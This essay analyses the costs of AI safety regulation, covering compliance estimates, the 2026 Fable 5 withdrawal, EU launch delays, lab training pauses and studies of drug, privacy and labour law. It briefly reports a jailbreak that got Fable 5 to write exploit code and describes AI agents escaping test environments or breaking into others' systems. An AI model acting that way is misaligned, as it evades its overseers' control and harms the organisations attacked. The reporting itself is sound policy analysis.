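The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that complying would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000. Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models later, so those figures don't cover frontier developers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) covers them, and estimates that the strictest requirements then under discussion would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. The Future Society, a nonprofit, was urging negotiators to adopt stricter rules, so a low figure helped its case, though it describes its assumptions as very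 conservative.

The table below compares the dollar estimates with a $100 million training run, roughly the scale of GPT-4, and with Alexander's $25 billion run. It converts hours to dollars at $395 an hour, the highest rate Rinehart mentions.

| What the estimate covers | Who produced it | Cost | Share of $100 million | Share of $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule, 333 hours | US government | $0.13 million | 0.13% | 0.0005% |
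| Federal reporting rule | Head of a payments company | Up to $0.82 million | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| June 2025 RAISE bill, 2,810 hours | Chatbots, at the request of Rinehart | $1.1 million | 1.1% | 0.004% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Alexander, on his blog | $25 million | 25% | 0.1% |

The tests cost more than twenty times as much as the highest estimate for complying with the RAISE bill. So for a developer that does not already test its models, whether a law requires testing affects the cost much more than how many documents it requires.

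Cost estimates in the billions come from privacy rules, not AI safety laws. California commissioned economists to estimate the cost of new privacy rules, which include risk assessments by businesses that handle personal information. They estimated that the assessments would take each business 120 hours in the first year. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do them, the total would be about 6.3 million hours, more than 1,200 times the federal estimate for frontier developers.

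### Costs that the estimates leave out

None of these figures includes the time companies spend waiting for an official decision, which could be the largest burden of a strict law. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative to create a state commission that could, in limited circumstances, delay increases in a model's capabilities. It expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Most of that money would come from companies, through registration fees, penalties and an annual charge of up to 0.5% of their California revenue or, in some cases, a charge based on their research spending there. Under the revenue-based charge, a company with $10 billion of revenue in the state would pay at most $50 million a year. The Office did not estimate the cost of delaying a model, but said companies might change their research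 or investment in response.

Each estimate also covers only one law. From January 2027 a large developer will have to follow three state laws at once, and New York allows only 72 hours for an incident report, far less than California, as The Paypers notes. The deadlines in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models vary with the severity of the incident, according to CSIS. Much of the content will be the same, but staff have to check every deadline and definition. However, the office under New York's Act may let companies meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard.

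Alexander's second 1% may soon be tested in practice. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes RAISE Act 2.0, a bill that would require companies to undergo annual outside safety audits, report quarterly on research that AI systems carry out, and have a senior officer certify their filings. Alexander's estimate covers rules like the audits, but not the other two requirements.

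### How long the laboratories spend on testing

AI labs publish the results of their safety tests but rarely say how many days or staff the tests took. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also said it did this in a relatively short time.

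A law that required 30 days of testing would not have delayed GPT-4, but it could have delayed o3 by more than three weeks if the required tests could not begin earlier. As training budgets have grown, testing has become a smaller share of a model's cost, but competition has left less time for it before release. The laws now in force don't set a minimum testing period, so they avoid this kind of delay.

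### Small developers and open models

A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a cheaper model's budget. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that training a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs tens of millions of euros. For a company at that threshold, all the testing in Alexander's estimate could cost nearly as much as the training. The Future Society's much lower figure suggests that the actual duties would not require anything that expensive.

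In *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Joshua Levine argues that complicated rules favour large companies, which already have legal and compliance teams, over start-ups and open-source developers. He also thinks the main long-run harm of regulation is that some products never get built, which a count of compliance hours would miss. This is reasonable, but he doesn't estimate how many products a safety law would prevent, and his paper covers every kind of AI law.

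The American safety laws deal with much of this problem through their thresholds. New York's Act uses the same revenue test as SB 53, so a smaller developer that exceeds the compute threshold does not need a safety framework. It must still report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. The Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. SB 53 similarly separates large developers from smaller ones, but its sponsors were slightly wrong to say it would impose "no burden on smaller companies", since a small company that trained a large enough model would have some duties.

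Company size does not seem to determine which companies object. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Meta refused to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, while Mistral, a much smaller company, said it would follow it, as did OpenAI and Microsoft. EU officials say following the code may reduce administrative costs, which would help a small company most.

If a law required lengthy tests, it could delay open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, more than closed ones. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can release it, watch how people use it and add safeguards later. An open developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to finish testing before release. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation that compute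 thresholds could burden open-source projects.

How much a safety law costs people who build on open models depends on how it defines a developer. New York's Act applies to someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A start-up that downloads a very large open model and fine-tunes it with little compute therefore appears to have no duties, even though the finished model took more than 10²⁶ operations in total. The Act also exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research on AI models.

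## What happened when rules and government orders did apply?

Most figures for the cost of safety duties are forecasts. But since 2023, governments have forced AI products off the market, companies have kept products out of Europe because of its laws, and laboratories have stopped their own training runs. These cases have dates, so we can measure how long each delay lasted and check whether it affected users or researchers.

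### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

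Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond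 seriously to Amazon's concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

| Date | What happened | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off both models for all users | 0 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 | 14 |
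| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide | 19 |

Lutnick announced on 30 June that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The public therefore lost Fable 5 for 19 days, though they could still use Anthropic's other models. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and those then go to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found the model worse than before, including on basic biology questions.

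Anthropic lost much less research. Lutnick did not tell it to delete the models or stop training new ones. The clearest effect on research was that the company's foreign employees could not use its best models for 14 days. Anthropic has not published how many people this affected or how much it slowed them down. If, for example, a third of its researchers were a tenth less productive for those two weeks, the company lost about half a day of research (14 × 1/3 × 1/10). If those researchers had done nothing, it would have lost less than five days. Other staff spent time on the new classifier and on talks with the government, but Anthropic has since released updates to both Fable and Mythos.

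The order was as strict as a release rule can be, since it cut off all users from a leading model overnight. But it did not undo the capability gain, because Anthropic still had the model.

Anthropic claimed at the time that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government did not apply it industry-wide. OpenAI released a comparable model to the public eight days after Fable 5 returned, although the model first had to go through a government review.

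### Government review before release

American officials were already testing unreleased models with the companies' consent. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

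President Trump set out a more formal process on 2 June in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to the models with the most advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", so the public could wait longer. Under its terms, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

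Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to get the power that the order had not created. Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

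The legal basis for Lutnick's order was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that he cited a rule about military intelligence users in a listed group of countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. It is also unclear whether letting somebody use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user sees the model's answers, not its parameters or code, and the Bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The government could argue that a rival might copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The essay finds that this argument fits poorly with existing rules, which don't treat merely potential access to a technology as a release of it.

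Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process, so a developer deciding whether to volunteer has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

OpenAI went through the process with GPT-5.6. It showed the model to officials for about a month, then began a limited preview on 26 June at the government's request. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that only about 20 government-approved companies could take part. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that general release was set for 9 July, 13 days after those companies got access. The review may have added less than 13 days, because OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, though less severely. The earlier month of previews overlapped with OpenAI's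 own safety testing, so it may not have delayed the release.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Sam Altman later called the process "very productive" and said it could be improved. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials had finished the voluntary framework by early August. The outlet's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that they had still not published it in September.

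Some people think earlier rules would have avoided the Anthropic dispute. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cites one source familiar with the dispute who said export controls might not have been needed if there had been a standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, supported the current effort to write rules but said "we should never have been here". The article notes that Biden's executive order made companies report whether users could get past a model's safeguards, until Trump rescinded it.

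This claim is also counterfactual, but it reverses the usual one because it blames the delay on the lack of an earlier rule. It is plausible for a rule that set a standard, but much weaker for a reporting duty like Biden's. Anthropic says the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so officials had access to information about them. They still had no agreed way to decide whether Amazon's finding justified withdrawing the model, and more test results would not have given them one.

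Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who opposed the June 2025 RAISE bill, blames a lack of expertise in government. Axios cites an Institute for Progress estimate that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work Trump has assigned it, but its operating budget is $15 million. If Frazier is right, an earlier law would not have helped unless Congress had also paid for people to carry it out.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

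On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order telling OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told users too little about the collection, and did not check their ages. OpenAI then blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. It restored the service four weeks later, on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

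The authority objected to how OpenAI trained its models, but the order had no known effect on training. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the order and did not withdraw it elsewhere.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers. They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Searches for ways around internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, so part of the recovery probably came from people getting back to ChatGPT.

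The 50% figure covers only two days, so it doesn't measure how much programmers depend on AI, though people often quote it that way. Programmers may have spent some of the lost time finding a way around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later version of the paper, used daily data on more than 36,000 users and reached quite different results. It found that the ban briefly increased the quantity and quality of less experienced users' output, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. One possible reason for the increase is that beginners had been spending time on poor suggestions from ChatGPT.

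The study is well designed because the order was sudden and other countries provide a comparison, but it measures a benefit of AI, the work people did with an existing model. Even if output did halve, as the earlier version reported, we could not infer from that whether OpenAI's models had stopped improving.

### Delayed launches in the European Union

Companies have kept several AI products out of the EU for months. Opponents of AI safety laws sometimes cite these delays as a warning, so it matters which laws caused them.

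| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 (US and UK) | July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 (US) | March 2025 | Privacy law |
| Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Withheld | "Unpredictable" regulation, according to Meta |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |

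Google postponed Bard after the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in Europe, said it had not received the company's assessment of the privacy risks. In June 2024, the commission asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta replied that it could not launch its assistant in Europe for the time being, and launched it nine months later. When Meta said it would withhold its image models, it cited only an unpredictable regulatory environment, but press reports at the time traced the problem to privacy law rather than the AI Act.

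Apple blamed the delay of Apple Intelligence on European iPhones on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open some of their features to rivals. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took this as an admission that Apple's features would restrict competition. Apple's explanation has some support, because European customers could use Apple Intelligence on their Macs in October 2024, five months before their iPhones. The Act's duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, whereas a rule about AI in general would have affected both.

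None of these delays came from a duty to prevent catastrophic harm. All the products in the table were released or withheld before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. The companies also had a reason to exaggerate, since they were lobbying to weaken the laws they blamed. The dates still show that European law can postpone products by four months to more than a year. They don't show any effect on capability, because Google, Meta and Apple had already built the products and were offering them elsewhere.

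### Did disclosure laws leave a trace?

If disclosure duties seriously slowed research, progress should have slowed after the EU duties began in August 2025, or after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. One rough way to check is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. GPT-4 scores about 126 on it, and OpenAI's o1 scores about 142.

The best models improved about as fast after the EU duties began as before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, just after the duties began. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on that model, which is a rise of roughly 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, puts growth since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, and a later estimate puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* also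 cited two benchmarks that suggested exponential improvement around the time the government was restricting Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

The actual figures already include whatever effect the laws had. To test a claimed effect, we therefore have to ask how fast progress would have been without them. If the laws reduced the speed of progress by a share s, the speed without them would have been:

speed without the laws = observed speed ÷ (1 − s)

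| Claimed slowdown | Implied speed without the laws |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16 points a year |
| 10% | 18 points a year |
| 25% | 21 points a year |
| 50% | 32 points a year |

It is hard to believe that the laws halved the pace of progress, because the underlying pace would have had to double just as the duties began, and the laws would have had to cancel that increase almost exactly. A 1% slowdown would be too small to detect, since it would lower the index by less than 0.2 points over 13 months, and Epoch AI's own tables differ by 0.4 points in their scores for o1. Even a 10% slowdown would be easy to miss. It would have lowered the index by about two points, roughly what the index gains in six or seven weeks, and the date of a single release can change the result by that much.

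The trend does not prove that the duties did not slow progress, for other reasons as well. Companies were spending more on computing every year, which could have hidden a modest slowdown. They may also have adjusted before the duties took effect. Models take months to build, and SB 53 had been in force for only eight months when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so companies had less reason to worry about these duties for the first year.

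There is also no good comparison group of unregulated developers, because the leading American laboratories all have these duties and Chinese laboratories differ in too many other ways, especially in their access to chips.

The index is evidence against the strongest version of the historical claim, that publishing safety frameworks and reports would have stopped research. It can't show whether Krishnan's milder claim about friction is correct.

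### The pauses that companies imposed on themselves

In 2026, AI laboratories paused their own work after AI agents escaped their test environments or broke into other organisations' systems. These pauses were longer than the delays that disclosure rules seem likely to cause.

| Company | When | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
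| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Starting date not given |
| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Some riskier reinforcement learning, and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training of its most capable models, and most of their use with tools | 11 days |
| Anthropic | November 2026 to January 2027 | Early training of its next model | At least six weeks |

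*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its August pause. The company still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, within days of restarting its largest training run. Later that month, it stopped the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had already built that model, so stopping the rollout delayed its release but did not delay a capability gain.

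OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October but did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted systems and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that internal use of its frontier models stopped and restarted along with the training. The pause therefore affected research more directly than the Fable 5 order did, although it was eight days shorter.

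Anthropic announced its longest delay on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the early training of its next model from November to January. He said no particular incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and move technical staff to safety work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused general releases of new advanced models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

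These delays are large compared with the cost of complying with disclosure rules. In the simple model that converts costs into delays, making training runs 1% or 2% more expensive delays a developer by two to five days. An 11-day delay corresponds to a cost increase of about 5%, and a six-week delay to about 20%. Anthropic accepted the six-week delay less than two weeks after first selling shares to the public, when investors were watching it closely.

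A six-week pause required by law could be more disruptive than a voluntary one. Each company chose when to stop, which work to exempt and when to restart, whereas a regulator might stop the wrong project or take longer to let it resume. Amodei regards stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable". CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026) also quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

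A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. A law that applied to every American company would leave their order roughly unchanged, and in that respect it might be easier to accept. This may be part of why Amodei has asked for mandatory testing and for laws that slow the whole industry. American companies could still lose ground to rivals abroad, whom the law might not reach.

The companies were also under some outside pressure when they paused. They had just seen the government withdraw Fable 5, and SB 53 already required them to follow their published safety frameworks. Some of these pauses might have been shorter without that pressure.

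Anthropic has also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to do research on future models. This resembles SB 1047's rule on internal use, but with a fixed waiting period. If Anthropic trained two new generations a year and its researchers could do nothing useful while they waited, the rule would delay research by 28 days a year. The actual delay should be much shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, but it will grow as each new model does more of the research.

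## What do medicines, privacy law and labour law show about regulation and innovation?

The AI laws now in force are too new for anyone to tell whether they have slowed research by a few per cent. Governments have regulated medicines, personal data and employment for much longer, and economists have tried to measure how those rules affected innovation. The best-known studies found a loss of innovation, though critics dispute how much of it the rules caused.

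### The 1962 drug amendments

Until 1962 the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse a new drug, and could refuse only if the manufacturer had not shown that it was safe. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments removed the deadline and made manufacturers prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also let the FDA stop or change a clinical trial at any point.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs made from a single chemical formula not sold before. An average of 41.5 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

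Peltzman built a simple model to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments. He assumed that manufacturers develop more drugs when they expect a bigger market, and that they judge its size from current prescriptions and spending on doctors. Development took about two years, so the number of drugs introduced in 1960 depended on the market in about 1958. The model fitted 1948 to 1962 fairly well. For later years, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than manufacturers introduced. The shortfall came to about 200 drugs by 1970.

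He also compared America with Britain. America got 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%.

The number of new drugs was already falling before the amendments passed, from a peak of 63 in 1959 to 27 just before passage. Peltzman's model attributes that fall to the market and predicts a recovery without the amendments, but it rests on only 15 yearly observations. If the number had instead stayed at 27 a year without the amendments, the law would account for a fall of 40%, compared with 61% under the model.

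Later economists considered other causes of the decline, such as researchers having already made the easier discoveries, or the thalidomide disaster having made manufacturers and doctors more careful whatever the law required. New drugs per dollar of research also fell in Britain, where the rules were looser, but by less than in America. This suggests that the amendments caused a good part of the decline, but not all. Britain is an imperfect comparison, though, because, as Peltzman points out, most new British drugs came from firms with large sales in America, and those firms might not develop a drug at all if the American rules made it unprofitable.

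Some of the missing drugs were only late. Doctors in the 1970s complained of a "drug lag", in which medicines reached British patients years before American ones. But a fixed delay lowers the count only once. If every drug had arrived two years late, the American count would have fallen by two years' worth of drugs, or about 82 of the 200 missing, so a two-year delay can't explain most of the shortfall.

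The law's main purpose was to keep ineffective drugs off the market, so a fall in the number of new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones did not work. Peltzman tried to test this by examining how demand for new drugs changed as doctors gained experience with them. If manufacturers had been selling many ineffective drugs before 1962, demand for those drugs should have dropped once doctors learned that they did not work. He concluded that patients lost far more by going without effective drugs than they saved on ineffective ones, and estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. This estimate leaves out safety, which he covered in a longer study.

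The burden of an approval rule also depends on how quickly the agency works. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits", although manufacturers still needed permission.

### Apps and venture capital after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 to any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, regardless of the firm's size or location. Firms must obtain consent for many uses of the data and let people see, correct and erase it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

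*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps left the store around the time the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

The researchers found new apps through Google's suggestions of similar ones, and found only 44% of them in the quarter they launched. Apps launched near the end of the study had less time to be found, so launches could seem to fall when they hadn't. To avoid this, the researchers compared apps found within the same number of quarters after launch.

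Their explanation starts with a developer who launches an app if the revenue it is likely to bring in, r, is greater than the cost of developing it, C. The GDPR raised that cost to C′ and, by restricting targeted advertising, reduced revenue by Δ. The developer now launches the app only if:

r − Δ > C′

This removes the apps that looked least promising. The loss matters because developers apparently can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps.

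Privacy researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to work with recent versions of Android, and it then began its first large clear-out of outdated apps. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, another half a million by the end of April, and about 750,000 more between 19 May and October. By this count, nearly half of the decline came before the GDPR applied. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop.

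This casts serious doubt on the figure of a third, because in Janßen and colleagues' own model, existing apps should leave when the law takes effect, not before. Until then, keeping an app in the store costs the developer nothing extra.

The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because launches on Apple's store also halved by late 2018, and Google's clear-out can't explain that. But Apple had begun rejecting apps made from commercial templates in 2017, so its store isn't a clean comparison either. The GDPR also applied to developers all over the world, so there were almost no unaffected developers to compare them with.

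Janßen and colleagues' October 2019 survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the effect. Its results suggest that apps were indeed lost, though probably far fewer than the headline figure.

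In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared the number of venture capital deals for new technology companies in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR, the monthly number of deals for European companies fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The fall was 34% for early-stage deals, and it was largest in the first six months.

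A comparison like this can overstate the loss if investors move their money from one region to the other. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals and ten move from Europe to America. Europe now has 90 and America 110, so Europe appears to be 18% behind, but it has lost only 10% of its deals and the world has lost none. The study also ended less than a year after the law took effect, so it can't show how much of the loss lasted.

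*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) uses a more careful design, comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all European start-ups equally. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. This is evidence that the GDPR reduced investment from abroad, but funding is an input to innovation, and none of these figures measures how many inventions Europe lost.

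### French firms just below 50 employees

French law imposes extra duties on firms that reach 50 employees. For example, they have to create a works council with its own budget and set up a health and safety committee. A firm with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow, and may invest less in research if success would make it hire more people.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen) uses tax and patent records from 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share of firms with one dropped sharply just below 50 employees.

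Since firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, the economists also studied how manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their products grew. They usually filed more patents, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, as one would expect if they were reluctant to grow.

Aghion and colleagues estimated that, across the whole economy, the duties acted like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to cut economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6% a year. Most of the reduction came from larger firms, which innovated less because growth was worth less to them. The loss was confined to patents for small improvements, which few later inventors cite. A firm that is going to cross the threshold wants to gain enough to justify the cost of the duties, so it has a reason to attempt a major innovation.

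The main challenge to this work is that firms may under-report how many employees they have. In French tax returns, far more firms declare 49 employees than 50. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recounted employees using social security records, which are much harder to manipulate, and the peak at 49 disappeared. Many firms had apparently grown past 50 and declared a lower number to avoid the duties, with little risk of punishment.

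Aghion and colleagues used tax returns that contain these declared employee numbers. The drop in patents among firms that report 49 employees still needs an explanation, but it may partly reflect which kinds of firms misreport their size. Askenazy and colleagues found signs that the threshold has only limited effects on growth, and they argue that studies that assume full compliance may overstate its cost. Supporters of a 2019 law that relaxed the French thresholds had relied on such studies.

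### Rules that encourage innovation

Regulation can also increase innovation. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that some rules, especially environmental ones, do this, an idea known as the Porter hypothesis. A well-designed rule sets a goal and lets firms decide how to meet it, and while looking for a way they may discover improvements they had overlooked.

Economists distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that such rules stimulate some innovation, from a strong version, that they leave firms more profitable than they would have been without them. Reviews of the research have mostly supported the weak version and found mixed evidence for the strong one. Even if the weak version is true, the rules can still reduce other innovation, because engineers working on a cleaner engine have less time to make it faster. For AI, the weak version would predict more research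 on testing and security, which might or might not make models more capable.

Studies of labour law have produced conflicting results. Aghion and colleagues cite two studies by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, which found more innovation where the law made it harder to dismiss people. The likely reason is that employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer can't deny them the rewards by threatening to dismiss them. But Autor, Kerr and Kugler studied the same changes in American state laws and found that productivity and employment fell. Griffith and Macartney found that job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation, the opposite of the French result.

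Rules can encourage innovation by protecting innovators from imitators. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that easing restrictions on generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines, discourages the development of new ones. It also finds that consumers gained more from the cheaper copies than they lost.

Safety rules could also increase sales by making buyers more confident. Peltzman considered this possibility for medicines. Doctors who can't tell good drugs from bad ones would value an independent check, but private companies may not supply one. Doctors might distrust an evaluator paid by the manufacturer, and an evaluator that sold its findings to doctors could not easily stop them from sharing the results. A government check could therefore raise demand by more than it cost manufacturers. The fall in new drugs after 1962 suggests that any such gain was smaller than the costs.

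American meat is a better example. In the 1880s Germany and several other European countries banned American pork, saying that it carried trichinosis, a disease caused by a parasitic worm. Congress introduced federal inspection of meat for export in 1890 and 1891. Germany lifted its ban later in 1891, partly because of the inspections and partly because it wanted to keep selling sugar to America duty-free. Other countries soon lifted their bans too, and American packers could sell in those markets again. Since the French manufacturers filed more patents when their markets grew, a safety rule that opens a market might also increase innovation.

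Something similar could happen if safety rules made hospitals or banks more willing to buy AI systems. Buyers would need to believe that the rules made the systems safer, and a published safety framework may not be enough to convince them.

### Which comparison fits which AI rule

These studies cover very different kinds of duty, and each is useful for judging only the AI rules that work in a similar way.

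| Rule studied | Who had to comply | Permission needed before sale? | Closest AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 drug amendments | Every company with a new drug | Yes | Approval rule |
| GDPR | Any firm handling the data of people in the EU | No | Privacy and bias rules that cover small businesses |
| French labour law | Firms with 50 or more employees | No | Any AI law with a size threshold |

The GDPR is a poor guide to the effects of AI safety laws because it applied to developers with very little money at stake. A developer whose app earns a few hundred euros a year will remove it rather than pay a lawyer. SB 53 places its strictest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which are unlikely to abandon a model to avoid writing a safety framework. The GDPR also reduced what some apps could earn, while SB 53 does not restrict how developers make money from their models.

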